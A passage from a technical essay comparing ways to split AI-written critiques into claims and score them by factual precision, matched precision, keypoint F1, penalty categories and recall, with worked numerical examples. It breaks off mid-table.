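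Splitting finely also removes context. "It divides by the new journey time" is short and checkable, but a grader who sees it alone does not know what "it" is or what was divided. A fuller version might say that the answer gets 25% because it divides the saving of six minutes by the new journey time of 24 minutes. That version makes sense by itself but contains several facts. If the extractor wrote 26 minutes by mistake, the claim would be false even though the critic was right.

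*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) addresses this conflict in fact-checking. It recommends that each claim carry just enough context to be understood alone. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) summarise the argument as a trade-off in which neither very fine nor very coarse claims are ideal. The advice is sensible, but someone still has to decide how much context is enough.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) tries to avoid the trade-off by giving claims an internal structure. One of its examples is a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. Keeping the sentence whole preserves its meaning, but a wrong year then makes the entire claim false. RefChecker, an older tool, splits the sentence into triples of subject, relation and object, which produces the awkward claim that "France's population of 64.5 million"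 excludes overseas departments. TriQua stores the population as the main claim and attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers. The grading model receives the claim and its qualifiers together but can mark each part wrong separately. A claim with m qualifiers counts as m + 1 units.

On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, the average gap between TriQua's scores and human factuality scores was 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on which of five models was used. The gap for VeriScore, which keeps the context inside each sentence, was 8.7 to 9.0 points. When Liu and colleagues scored each TriQua claim as a whole, the gap was 9.2 to 10.1 points. These differences are modest, and the human scores were shares of atomic facts, which favours a method that counts small units.

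A harder test used 200 GPT-4 answers on subjects such as business and virology. Two other models judged whether each extracted claim followed from the original text and whether it made sense on its own.

| Tool | Follows from the text (%) | Makes sense alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker (triples) | 90.6–92.9 | 91.3–92.4 |
| VeriScore (full sentences) | 95.7–97.0 | 96.8–98.0 |
| TriQua (triples with qualifiers) | 98.1–98.5 | 94.2–95.4 |

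No tool scored best on both measures. Liu and colleagues found that some of VeriScore's claims included context that was not in the source, which is the risk of making every claim complete. Triples did worst on both measures here, although they had done well on the biographies. Critiques are probably closer to the harder material, since they are full of reasons, comparisons and conditions.

A claim can also stay short if the grading model gets the context separately. For its truth labels, MetaCritique gives GPT-4 the question and the answers but not the rest of the critique. A claim such as "this step is unnecessary" would therefore still be unclear if the critic had named the step one sentence earlier.

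Dey and Collomosse tested both splitting claims and adding context in fact-checking. Their main method breaks a claim into up to six fixed slots: who, what, when, where, why and how. Judging the slots separately worked badly on short claims. On FEVER, a collection of factual claims with evidence, one model was 88.7% accurate when it judged claims whole but 61.1% accurate when it judged the slots separately.

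They then let the model split each claim into as many atomic facts as it contained. The same model's accuracy on FEVER rose to 93.3%. Across three models and four datasets, atomic splitting beat judging the claim whole in six of the twelve combinations and lost in the other six, by 7.4 points at worst. Short FEVER claims stayed close to a single fact, while more complicated claims in another dataset split into about three. This suggests the number of pieces should depend on the text. A form with five or six boxes to fill is likely to produce pieces that the text does not contain.

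Showing the model the full claim alongside each atomic fact improved accuracy in nine of the twelve combinations. But it also made the model call more claims supported, and in eleven combinations the evidence actually implied a smaller share of the claims it called supported. A grader that sees the text around a claim in a critique might likewise accept a weak claim because the surrounding argument sounds good.

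Requiring a verbatim quote is an easier precaution. Gusev has the extractor write a short paraphrase that stands alone and copy the reviewer's exact words. The paraphrase supplies the context, and the quote lets someone check that the extractor did not invent the claim. Li and colleagues also require a quote, and they forbid the extractor from correcting the critic's mistakes or adding missing evidence. Without that rule, the extractor could easily repair a bad critique while splitting it.

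### Hard cases

The definitions differ most on sentences that do more than state a fact. The table compares the rules and worked examples in three of the extraction prompts. It also includes one entry from the sheet that human raters used to assess MetaCritique's lists.

| Case | MetaCritique | One problem, one fix | EnGRICH |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault and its cause | Examples go both ways | One claim | Splits only independent points |
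| Advice | A claim | The underlying problem is the claim | No specific rule |
| Praise | Examples go both ways | Left out | Kept, even when vague |
| Overall verdict | Kept in the Kevin example | No specific rule | Left out |
| Repetition | Redundant claims lower a list's rating | Merged | Every occurrence kept |

**"Wrong because".** Suppose the reviewer had written that the figure of 25% is wrong because the answer gives no source for the journey times. Both halves are true, so each would pass if the grading model checked them separately. The explanation is still false, since a source would not have fixed the division. Dey and Collomosse describe a similar failure in fact-checking, where a system finds evidence for each part of a claim but that evidence does not support the claim as a whole.

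Keeping the sentence whole would expose the false explanation, but the critic would get no credit for noticing that the figure was wrong. Adding a third claim, "the missing source caused the error", would solve both problems, though it would make the list longer. TriQua's structure might also work, because it allows a cause as a qualifier, but Liu and colleagues tested it on factual text, not critiques.

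MetaCritique's worked examples don't consistently treat a statement and its reason as one claim. One example keeps together the statement that sunlight is the right answer "as it is the oldest heat source", but splits "since sunlight comes to earth, it is on earth itself" into two claims and drops the "since". Gusev's clearer rule counts a cause and its consequence as one claim, because the authors would deal with both at once.

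**Comparisons.** Splitting "Answer A explains the calculation more clearly than answer B" into a claim about each answer would change what the critic said, because both answers could be clear or both unclear. EnGRICH's extraction keeps a comparison on one criterion whole, so "clearer" would be one claim and "clearer and better sourced" would be two. In the points that Li and colleagues use in training, each point has to be a concrete statement about either answer A or answer B, and has to name that answer. These points are easier to check against the answers, but they make a purely relative judgment harder to express.

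One critique in MetaCritique's prompt is that a summary leaves out Andre Ward's victory in a rematch. The prompt's example list treats this as one claim, but it contains at least two: the summary doesn't mention the victory, and Ward did win. If he had lost, the first claim would still be true, but a writer who followed the critique would add a falsehood to the summary. A careful split would list both claims, and perhaps a third, that the victory was important enough to include.

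If a reviewer says that a paper lacks comparisons with two named methods, that could count as one claim or two. Under Gusev's rules for matching problems, each missing comparison counts separately because each would need its own experiment. A general complaint that the paper has too few comparisons could count as one claim, even if it took more work to fix.

A conditional sentence has to stay whole. A critic who writes "If the 30 minutes included waiting time, the comparison is unfair" has not said that the 30 minutes included waiting time, or that the comparison is unfair. Splitting the sentence at the comma would attribute both statements to the critic. None of the three prompts has a rule specifically for conditionals. EnGRICH's instruction to preserve the critic's qualifications would cover this example, and under Gusev's rule the claim might become that the answer does not say what the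 30 minutes include.

**Hedges.** Removing "may" from "the journey times may be out of date" turns a suspicion into a definite criticism, but keeping it makes the claim almost impossible to refute. Keeping a hedge can also misrepresent the critic. In the sunlight example, the critique concedes that sunlight "might" be produced in the sun but adds that it does not stay there. The "might" signals a concession rather than doubt, so the extracted claim, "Sunlight might be produced in the sun", makes the critic sound unsure of something obvious.

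Gusev counts softened points and points that a reviewer has marked as resolved. That suits a study of which problems reviewers raised, but would work less well for a study of their accuracy, because a reviewer who says "this may be a problem" takes less risk of being wrong than one who says "this is a problem".

MetaCritique treats advice as a claim in its own right, so "the answer should mention the government's response" gets a label like any other claim. MultiCritique treats a suggested revision as part of the flaw it would repair. Gusev's prompt reduces a comment to the problem behind it, so a request for error bars becomes the claim that the paper has none. This reduction avoids the question of whether advice can be true, but a reviewer who spots a real fault and recommends a useless repair would look the same as one who recommends a good repair.

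Gusev leaves out praise because it needs no fix. But a reward model's comparison of two answers has to cover their strengths, so leaving praise out of EnGRICH would remove that part of the reasoning. Some praise is also worth checking in ordinary critiques. "The multiplication is correct" in the pens example identifies a step the writer should keep, whereas "clearly written" could appear in almost any review.

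Gusev's prompt has a test for comments of that kind. A claim is specific only if it names a concrete element of the paper, such as a table or a dataset, and general if a reviewer could paste it into most other reviews in the field. When two models extracted the same claim, they agreed on this label 89.7% of the time. That figure is less impressive if most claims are specific anyway, but the test at least defines "worth checking" in a way two graders can apply.

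MetaCritique counts an overall verdict, such as "The answer is wrong", as a claim. EnGRICH leaves out a bare verdict because the reward model outputs its choice separately, and that choice has its own score. MultiCritique also keeps the overall judgment out of its list of flaws. One practical reason to exclude the verdict is that it can repeat another claim. The last sentence of the bus critique, for example, adds nothing to the statement that 25% is wrong, because the question asked only for the percentage. In another critique, though, the verdict might be the only indication of whether the faults matter.

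Merging repeated points makes sense for counting distinct problems. It would hide a flaw if the aim is to judge the writing, because making the same point three times makes a critique worse. EnGRICH's extraction keeps every occurrence, but only one can match a given point in the human critique. The scoring prompt for key arguments penalizes repetition much more heavily, giving a repetitive critique a score of zero.

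Splitting can also create repetition that was not in the text. If a sentence mentions two trophies that the footballer Ronaldo won while playing for Corinthians, TriQua may extract two claims, each with the club attached. This gives four units for three pieces of information, because the club appears twice. Liu and colleagues remove such duplicates before scoring. A critique that lists three faults in "the second step" could create the same repetition if every claim had to name the step.

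### Is there a natural smallest unit?

If critiques had natural atoms, these disagreements would be mistakes that better extraction could remove. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024), Miriam Wanner and four colleagues drew on logical atomism to look for a principled way to split text. Bertrand Russell developed this philosophical view, which holds that the analysis of a complex statement ends in simple ones. Each simple statement says that a thing has a property or that several things stand in a relation. The paper also introduced a measure of splitting quality, which Liu and colleagues describe as the share of extracted claims that the original text supports.

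Logical atomism works well for "Nick is injured and in bed". The sentence is true exactly when both parts are true, so a grader loses nothing by checking them separately. But critiques depend heavily on words that don't work like "and". Even if "the figure is wrong" and "there is no source" are both true, it doesn't follow that the figure is wrong because there is no source. "Should", "more clearly than" and "overall" cause similar problems.

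Splitting a claim also has no obvious stopping point. "Clearly written" could mean that the sentences are short, the steps are in order and the terms are familiar, and each of those could be split again. Graders usually stop because nobody needs a finer breakdown.

The counts from different tools are consistent with there being no natural unit for a claim. From the same 200 GPT-4 answers, RefChecker extracted 5,198 triples, VeriScore 10,686 sentences, and TriQua 15,216 units before removing duplicates. The tests did not measure how much of each answer the claims covered, so some of the gap may come from content that a tool missed, but a threefold range would be surprising if all three tools were splitting the answers into the same natural unit.

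Gusev checked an extractor, the OpenAI model GPT-6 Luna, on 218 reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Other researchers had already split these reviews into 1,930 criticisms, or about 8.9 per review. The model and the researchers mostly agreed on which passages were critical but disagreed on how many criticisms those passages contained. The model found at least one claim in 96.7% of the human criticisms, and only 0.7% of its claims fell outside all of them. But it listed 3.0 more claims per review than the researchers did, and it split 30% of their criticisms into more than one claim.

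A shared rule brought the counts much closer. When three other models followed the same extraction prompt on a separate set of reviews, they listed an average of 7.4 claims per review, against Luna's 7.6. This suggests that much of the earlier difference came from the rule, although the models may still have drawn different boundaries between claims.

The unit is best treated as a convention, chosen to suit the purpose of the score. Someone who wants to know how much work a review creates for the authors should count the fixes it asks for. Someone who wants to know whether a critique would mislead its readers needs smaller units, including premises such as "sugar is sweet", since any of them could be false. To find out whether a reward model chose an answer for good reasons, it makes sense to count the reasons that could have decided the choice.

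Some conventions are wrong for any of these purposes, such as splitting a conditional into two assertions when the critic asserted neither part. Dey and Collomosse set a useful minimum in their atomic-splitting prompt, which requires every name, number, date and qualifier to appear in some claim and allows no new information. A purpose may justify leaving out some claims, such as praise, but the extractor should do so by a stated rule.

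This view weakens Sun and colleagues' reason for counting units. The number of claims measures how much information a critique contains only relative to a splitting rule, and MetaCritique's rule allowed between four and six claims for the bus critique. Scores computed under different rules are also not comparable, even when both are called "precision".

Comparisons made under a single rule can depend less on the choice of rule than the individual figures do. Gusev measured how many problems two reviews of the same paper shared, as a percentage of the problems in the review that raised fewer. At ICLR, a machine learning conference, the average rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Under a looser rule, which counted two criticisms as shared if they concerned the same part of the paper, the average rose from 33.6% to 44.0%. The looser rule more than doubled the average in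 both years, but the rise was similar, at 10.4 percentage points instead of 9.3.

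## What precision measures: true claims or matched claims

Methods differ in how they calculate a critique's precision. MetaCritique checks whether each claim is true. RM-NLHF, the training method from Wang and colleagues' *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, checks whether each claim also appears in a critique written by a person. EnGRICH checks the critique only against a list of decisive points, called keypoints, and ignores the rest of the critique.

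| Method | Precision | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| MetaCritique | True claims / all claims in the critique | False claims |
| RM-NLHF | Matched claims / all claims in the critique | Any claim that is not in the reference critique, true or false |
| EnGRICH | m / (m + e) | Misstated keypoints |

In the last row, m is the number of keypoints the critique states correctly, and e is the number it misstates. A third count, u, is the number of keypoints it omits or covers only in part, and this count affects only recall.

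In RM-NLHF, a grading model counts the arguments in the hypothesis and reference critiques, then looks for a match in the reference for each hypothesis argument. Matching arguments must have the same meaning and take the same stance towards the same answer, so praise of answer A for its detail can't match praise of answer B for its detail. Each hypothesis argument can match only once. The matching prompt contains the two critiques but not the question or the answers, so the grading model can't check whether a matched claim is true.

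EnGRICH gives its grading model the question and the answers but instructs it to judge only how the critique treats the keypoints. If a keypoint is that answer B's multiplication is wrong, a critique that calls B "less detailed" misses the keypoint, and one that says B's multiplication is correct misstates it.

### Three scores for one critique

Suppose a train leaves at 09:40 and travels 150 km at 60 km/h, and the problem is to find how many minutes the journey takes and when the train arrives. The answer given is "150 / 60 = 2.5 hours, which is 2 hours 50 minutes, so the train arrives at 12:30." The correct values are 150 minutes and 12:10.

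The reference critique makes four claims, which can also serve as EnGRICH's keypoints: the method is right, 12:30 is wrong, the answer wrongly turns 2.5 hours into 2 hours 50 minutes, and the train should arrive at 12:10. The hypothesis critique is:

> The arrival time of 12:30 is wrong. The answer mistakenly turns 2.5 hours into 2 hours 50 minutes, and the train should arrive at 12:20. The answer also uses the wrong departure time and does not give the journey time in minutes.

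| Claim in the hypothesis critique | True? | In the reference critique? | Keypoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:30 is wrong | Yes | Yes | Stated correctly |
| The conversion to 2 hours 50 minutes is a mistake | Yes | Yes | Stated correctly |
| The train should arrive at 12:20 | No | No | Misstated |
| The answer uses the wrong departure time | No | No | None |
| The answer does not give the time in minutes | Yes | No | None |

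MetaCritique's precision is 3/5, or 0.60. RM-NLHF's is 2/5, or 0.40, and EnGRICH's is 2/3, or 0.67. (RM-NLHF and EnGRICH grade comparisons of two answers, and RM-NLHF normally counts only decisive arguments, but using the same five claims throughout isolates the effect of the formulas.)

EnGRICH gives the highest score because the false claim about the departure time doesn't concern any keypoint. If the critic added ten more false claims of that kind, EnGRICH's precision would still be 0.67, while MetaCritique's would fall to 0.20 and RM-NLHF's to 0.13. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures quality only relative to the supplied keypoints. The advantage of their method is that the grading model never has to split the critique and labels every keypoint in one call.

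To test finished models, Li and colleagues use a different score that does count every claim. A language model rates how well each extracted claim matches each item in a human reference, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. A program then pairs claims with items to maximize the total rating, M. With a claims in the critique and h items in the reference, the score is 2M/(a + h). Its precision part, M/a, is matched precision with partial credit, so any claim missing from the reference lowers it, whether the claim is true or false.

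### Real faults that the reference missed

The claim about minutes shows the difference between factual and matched precision most clearly. Without it, two of the hypothesis critique's four claims are true and the same two are matched, so both precisions are 0.50. Adding this true but unmatched claim raises factual precision to 0.60 and lowers matched precision to 0.40. Matched precision therefore penalizes the critic for correctly noticing that the answer ignored part of the question.

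The table shows how each score changes when a critic adds one claim to a critique that already has both passing and failing claims.

| Added claim | Factual precision | Matched precision | EnGRICH's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, and in the reference | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| True, but not in the reference | Rises | Falls | No change |
| False, and contradicts a true keypoint | Falls | Falls | Falls |
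| False, and unrelated to the reference | Falls | Falls | No change |
| False, but repeats a mistake in the reference | Falls | Rises | Rises |

The last row assumes that the grading model labels truth correctly. If the reference critique had given the arrival time as 12:20, the hypothesis critique would have earned credit for its mistake under both RM-NLHF and EnGRICH. A critic who wrote 12:10 would have been marked as misstating a keypoint.

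These effects are small when the reference is nearly complete and its author knows more than the critic. They become serious when the critic is the better reviewer. Suppose a paper has ten real faults and the reference names four. A critic who reports all ten has a factual precision of 1.00 and a matched precision of 0.40. A critic who reports exactly the reference's four scores 1.00 on both. Matched precision ranks the weaker critic higher, and the gap grows as the better critic finds more. (The same gaps in the reference also affect recall.)

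A reference can omit true claims simply because it is short. In Sun and colleagues' test set, the human-written critiques had fewer than half as many claims as the model-written ones. If the human critiques were the references, and each of their claims could match only one model claim, the models' pooled matched precision could not exceed 3.31/8.10, or 0.41. Yet human labellers judged 71.9% of the models' claims true.

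RM-NLHF reduces this problem by counting only decisive arguments, which excludes much of what a short reference would leave out. But when there is a fatal error, RM-NLHF makes it the only reference argument, which can bring the problem back. A critique that names the fatal error and gives two other decisive reasons has a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.50. RM-NLHF accepts a critique as sound only if its F1 is above 0.50, so this one would fail even if all three reasons were true.

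Wang and colleagues found that 20–30% of correct verdicts come with flawed critiques, with a rate of 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They identified flawed critiques by comparing them with human ones, so some of the "flawed" critiques may have given good reasons that the human reviewer didn't mention.

Wang and colleagues tested whether matching is a reasonable stand-in for correctness. They labelled 49 model-written critiques by hand as correct or incorrect, then compared several automatic methods with those labels. In the direct method, a model rated the critique's overall accuracy, given the question and the two answers. The other methods matched the critique against a human one, using either all the arguments or only the decisive ones. The table shows how many times out of 49 each method agreed with the hand labels.

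| Grading model | Direct rating | Precision, all arguments | Recall, all arguments | Precision, decisive arguments | F1, decisive arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 | 39 | 46 | 44 | 45 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 | 36 | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 | 38 | 37 | 37 | 36 |

For the two stronger models, precision over all arguments did worse than recall, but counting only decisive arguments improved it. This is consistent with sound critiques often making points that the human reviewer had left out. The sample is small, though, so a difference of one or two critiques means very little.

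The F1 from Gemini's matching of decisive arguments was wrong on 4 of the 49 critiques, about 8%. This supports the broad finding that models often reach the right verdict for poor reasons, but errors at that rate could noticeably shift an estimate of 26%.

The direct rating's poor results don't show that factual precision would do badly, because the model rated each critique as a whole and without a reference answer, whereas MetaCritique uses a reference answer to check each claim. The scores' meaning also depends on how many critiques in the sample were correct. If only 13 were, a judge that approved every critique would score 13, as GPT-4o mini did, and one that rejected every critique would score 36. Several of the matching results would then look much less impressive.

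Matched precision is still worth using because many comparisons of answers have no reference answer, and a human critique at least records what one careful reader thought mattered. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a model compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It rates both as factually correct and ranks the first higher for its structure. The human reviewer also prefers the first, but because the second has historical inaccuracies, such as blaming the revolution mainly on Louis XVI's weakness. The praise for the structure may well be true, but a reader who relied on it would miss the more important reason to prefer the first answer.

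Factual precision can also be inaccurate when the reference answer is wrong, and the grading model may miss a fault that is too subtle for the critique's other readers. But matched precision marks down a newly discovered fault even when the grading model makes no mistakes.

A better procedure for strong critics would be to match the claims first and then check whether the unmatched ones are true. The train critique would then have two matched claims, one true addition and two false claims, a breakdown that its precision of 0.40 doesn't show. This takes more work, and the most valuable additions may be the hardest to verify.

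### Two lists behind one F1

F1 normally comes from one set of matches. Claims found in both critiques are true positives (TP), claims found only in the hypothesis critique are false positives (FP), and claims found only in the reference critique are false negatives (FN). Precision is TP/(TP + FP), recall is TP/(TP + FN), and their harmonic mean simplifies to

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

RM-NLHF's score has this form because the same number of matches goes into precision and recall. MetaCritique's doesn't, because its two scores come from different lists and different tests. If T of the H claims in the hypothesis critique are true, and the critique entails E of the N claims in the reference, then

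F1 = 2TE / (TN + EH).

This equals the usual formula only when T and E are the same number. In the Kevin and Nick example, T is 5 and E is 2, so the usual formula has no single number of true positives to use. Using 5 would give 0.67 and using 2 would give 0.44, while MetaCritique's F1 is 0.51. The difference doesn't show in the pens example, because three claims passed in each list and both formulas give 0.67.

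A harmonic mean of two shares that measure different things is a valid summary, but it doesn't measure how much two critiques overlap. Adding the claim about minutes to the train critique raises MetaCritique's F1 from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers the matched F1 from 0.50 to 0.44. Recall stays at 0.50 because the critique covers two of the four reference claims either way.

Matched F1 also can't show which of two critiques is better, because swapping the hypothesis and reference swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged. The reference counts as better only because someone chose it as the reference. MetaCritique's F1 can change after a swap because its truth test then applies to the other critique's claims.

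EnGRICH uses the standard formula with unusual counts. Its true positives are the m correctly stated keypoints, its false positives are the e misstated ones, and its false negatives are the u missing ones plus the e misstated ones. This gives

F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A misstated keypoint counts twice, once as a false statement and once as a point the critique failed to make. The train critique has m = 2, u = 1 and e = 1, for an F1 of 4/7, or 0.57. Leaving out the arrival time would have raised F1 to 0.67, and giving the correct time would have raised it to 0.86. Omitting a keypoint therefore scores higher than misstating it, which seems right for a critique that someone will act on. Wrong statements about anything other than the keypoints do not lower the score.

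### Which claims can be true or false

Factual precision requires every claim to have a truth value. MetaCritique prompts the grading model to label a claim true if it is a factual statement, appears in the relevant information or follows logically from it, and false otherwise. There is no label for "cannot tell" or "a matter of opinion".

Facts about the answer fit this rule best. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the question is whether a shelf would fit in a garage or a corner, and the answer chooses the garage. The claim "this answer is wrong" is true because the reference answer chooses the corner. Even this simple label depends on the reference answer being correct, but two people who accept the reference should agree on the label.

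Background facts are usually checkable too, although their wording can make a true or false label debatable. Another worked example concerns an article about an airport that wants longer opening hours. The prompt labels "William Curtis wants to increase opening hours" false because the article attributes the wish to the airport. But Curtis is the airport's director, and in the article he worries about what will happen if the extension is refused, so many readers would call the claim true, or at worst imprecise.

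A grader needs a standard as well as facts to judge an evaluative claim. The prompt labels "clear and concise" false for the answer about the dog because of the missing direction. That is a good reason to call the explanation incomplete, but whether it makes the explanation unclear depends on what "clear" means, and the answer was certainly concise. A grader could reasonably have labelled the claim true, or split it and labelled the parts differently.

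Advice is even harder to judge as true or false, because "the answer should be shorter" recommends a change instead of describing something. The grading model has to turn it into a statement that could be true, perhaps that the answer is too long or that a shorter one would be better. The first can be true when the second is false, since cutting the wrong part of an overlong answer can make it worse.

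In the Kevin and Nick example, the advice to focus on Kevin being versatile because he is uninjured is labelled false, and the advice to give a more concise and clear explanation is labelled true. But Kevin being uninjured is consistent with the reference answer. The model's explanation was only three sentences long, and its fault was choosing the wrong name. It's hard to find a rule that would produce both labels, apart from a general sense of which advice sounds more reasonable.

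These labels can greatly change the score. Four of the seven claims in that critique are evaluations or advice, and two of the other three are true. Precision could be anywhere from 2/7 to 6/7 (0.29 to 0.86) depending on how the grader labels the four debatable claims, so the published figure of 0.71 is less exact than it looks.

There is a reasonable case for labelling such claims anyway. Critiques are partly meant to give advice, and a score that ignored it would let a critic recommend a harmful change without penalty. Many evaluations also rest on something checkable, such as a missing step. The extra postgraduate agreed with 86% of the gold labels on model-written critiques, so the labels are not arbitrary. But that figure covers all kinds of claims, so agreement on advice and evaluations could be much lower.

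Adding a third label for claims that nobody can check, and leaving them out of the count, would give the Kevin critique a precision of 2/3 but would also reward vagueness. A critic could get a perfect score by writing one safe fact and ten opinions, rather than making eleven specific criticisms that could each be wrong.

Matched precision measures how many of a critique's claims also appear in the reference critique, whether or not they are true. For a claim like "the explanation is unclear", this is arguably a better test than checking truth directly, because agreement between competent readers is most of the evidence anyone could have. But a single reference is a poor measure of agreement, because a reference writer who didn't mention clarity may have found the explanation clear or may have had more important things to say. RM-NLHF counts the claim as unmatched in both cases.

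EnGRICH limits the problem by restricting what can become a keypoint. Its prompt for generating keypoints calls for concrete claims with evidence that a grader can check directly against the task and the answers, but allows points about style or creativity where the task depends on them. "The story's ending contradicts its second paragraph" would qualify more easily than "the story is dull", although dullness might be the better reason to prefer another story.

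### More labels than true and false

A single label also doesn't show how a criticism is wrong. A critic may point to a real fault but explain it badly, exaggerate it or propose a repair that makes things worse. MultiCritique separates these cases by having GPT-4 put each unit into one of seven categories. Human annotators chose the categories and gave each a penalty.

| Category | Meaning | Penalty |
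|---|---|---|
| Correct | The flaw is real and the suggestion helps | 0 |
| No flaw | The criticised text is fine | 5 |
| Wrong description | The account of the flaw is inaccurate or unreasonable | 4 |
| Wrong suggestion | The revision is unreasonable or adds new problems | 4 |
| Wrong criterion | The flaw is real but filed under the wrong heading | 2 |
| Wrong severity | The critic misjudges how serious the flaw is | 1 |
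| Unhelpful suggestion | The revision is reasonable but may not improve the answer | 1 |

This scheme suits advice much better than true-or-false labels do. GPT-4 judges whether a suggestion would introduce errors and whether it would help, so harmless but useless advice gets a small penalty and harmful advice a large one. The scheme would treat the false diagnosis in the pens critique as a wrong description of a real flaw, whereas MetaCritique treats it as a false claim, the same as a complaint about a correct step.

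GPT-4 classifies the units using four models' critiques of the same answer, a task description, a list of criteria and, except for mathematics and coding, a reference response. A unit can be correct even if only one critic found the flaw, so the scheme tests whether a criticism is sound rather than whether critics agree. The other critiques can help GPT-4 detect a mistake, though they could also bias it against a criticism that nobody else made.

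Lan and colleagues add up the penalties for each critique, and a lower total is better. This total can rank critiques differently from precision. Suppose critiques A and B have four units each. In A, two units are correct, one has the wrong severity and one makes an unhelpful suggestion. In B, three are correct and one describes an invented flaw. If only fully correct units count as correct, precision is 0.50 for A and 0.75 for B. But their penalties total 2 and 5, so A ranks higher on that measure. A is probably the safer critique for a writer who plans to follow every suggestion.

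Unlike precision, the total penalty grows with a critique's length. Ten units with slightly wrong severities add up to 10, twice the penalty for a critique whose only unit is an invented flaw. An empty critique gets a perfect 0. Dividing by the number of units would remove the penalty for length, but a critic could then dilute the penalty for an invented flaw by adding easy, correct units.

Choosing among seven categories is also harder than choosing between two, and the categories can overlap. If a critic exaggerates a flaw and suggests an excessive repair, GPT-4 has to classify that unit as either a severity problem, with a penalty of 1, or a suggestion problem, with a penalty of 4.

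Lan and colleagues accept that the classification may be inaccurate, so they check it by comparing the revisions that the critiques lead to. When the penalty totals of two critiques differ by more than 5, four small models each revise the answer eight times using each critique. A reward model scores the revisions, except in mathematics, where the test is whether the final answer is correct. They keep the pair only if the critique with the lower penalty also leads to better revisions on average. This measures the effect of following each critique as a whole, so it can't show which suggestion helped.

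## What recall measures and where the reference comes from

Recall is the share of one particular reference critique that the hypothesis critique covers. It is easy to misread as the share of all real faults that the critic found. That share is usually unknown, because nobody knows how many faults a paper, answer or code change has.

The example is again a paper with ten real faults and a reference critique that lists four of them, faults 1 to 4. Three critics review the paper, and none makes a false claim.

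| Critic | Faults found | Recall against the reference | Share of all ten faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1–4 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Ben | 3–9 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Cara | 5–10 | 0/4 = 0.00 | 0.60 |

Ada has the highest recall although she found the fewest faults. Cara found six real problems, but her recall is 0, the same as for an empty critique. Her matched precision would also be 0, so using F1 would not raise her score.

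A short reference would do less harm if the faults it lists were a random sample of the ten, because recall would then equal the true share on average. Ben's recall against four randomly chosen faults would average 0.70, with a standard deviation of about 0.19 on a single paper, and these errors would even out over many papers.

Reviewers tend to write down the faults that are easiest to see. Suppose a paper has ten faults, four easy and six hard, and a critic finds each easy one 90% of the time and each hard one 20% of the time. The critic will find 4.8 of the ten on average, a recall of 0.48. If the reference lists only the easy faults, average recall will be 0.90, and testing more papers of the same kind won't bring it closer to the true figure. An incomplete reference can therefore raise a mediocre critic's score as well as lower a good one's.

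### Faults known in advance

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by using known faults. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes a test of model reviewers in which researchers planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of work. Recall is then well defined as the share of planted errors found. But the work could already have contained other defects, and the test counted a correct report of one of those as a false positive. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than natural ones.

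*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) uses natural defects from open-source Python projects, with one known defect for each code change. The best review systems found about a third of them. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. Most of its useful comments must have been about something other than the known defect, so 8.1% is a poor estimate of the share of all problems it noticed.

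A correct patch can also supply the reference. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) does this and reports only how many of the patch's findings the reviewers recovered. It does not report precision because a comment outside the reference may still be valid and the patch may be only one of several good designs. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) uses tests generated from human review comments, and running them determines whether a problem remains. This avoids disputes over wording, but the tests cover only problems that a human reviewer raised and that a test can detect.

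*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* warns that when a program's written description leaves the correct value open, recall against a test suite depends as much on the benchmark as on the auditor.

### Three ways to decide coverage

Even with a fixed reference, recall depends on what counts as covering a claim. MetaCritique counts a reference claim as covered if the hypothesis critique as a whole entails it, while RM-NLHF pairs claims one to one and counts the matches. Common Correct F1 (CC-F1), which Li and colleagues use to test finished reward models, also pairs claims one to one but gives partial credit.

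To compare the three, suppose two answers, A and B, are drafts of a notice of at most 50 words telling residents that the water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 12. A human reviewer prefers B and gives three reasons, R1 to R3. The hypothesis critique makes four claims, H1 to H4. For CC-F1, a language model rates every possible pair:

| | H1: A ignores the instructions on the day, length and hours | H2: A says Wednesday, not Tuesday | H3: B has a friendlier tone | H4: B suggests filling a kettle |
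|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: A gives the wrong day | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R2: A is over 50 words | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R3: A doesn't say when the water returns | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rating of 1 means both claims make the same concrete point, 0.75 means a minor gap, and 0.5 means an important gap. A claim that only mentions part of the point gets 0.25. Claims that are vague, contradictory or about the wrong answer get 0. H1 names each topic but doesn't say what is wrong, so 0.5 is a plausible rating, though a strict judge might call it vague and give it 0.

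The program that chooses the pairs can use each row and each column only once. It pairs H2 with R1 for 1 point and H1 with either R2 or R3 for 0.5, so the total, M, is 1.5. Pairing H1 with R1 would leave H2 without a match and reduce the total to 0.5, so the program compares whole sets of pairs instead of working down the list.

Here the hypothesis critique has a = 4 claims and the reference has h = 3. Precision (M/a) is 0.375, recall (M/h) is 0.50, and CC-F1 (2M/(a + h)) is 3/7, or 0.43.

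Without the one-to-one rule, each reason would get its best rating from any claim. The total would be 2.0 and recall would be 0.67, because H1 would earn credit for both R2 and R3. A critique containing only H1, a single broad complaint, would get a recall of 0.50, compared with 0.17 under the rule. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues say they match one to one because a model could otherwise improve its score by writing one broad reason that fits several human ones.

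The next table shows how much H1 can change recall under each method.

| Method | Recall if H1 earns nothing | Recall if H1 earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment by the whole critique | 0.33 | 1.00 |
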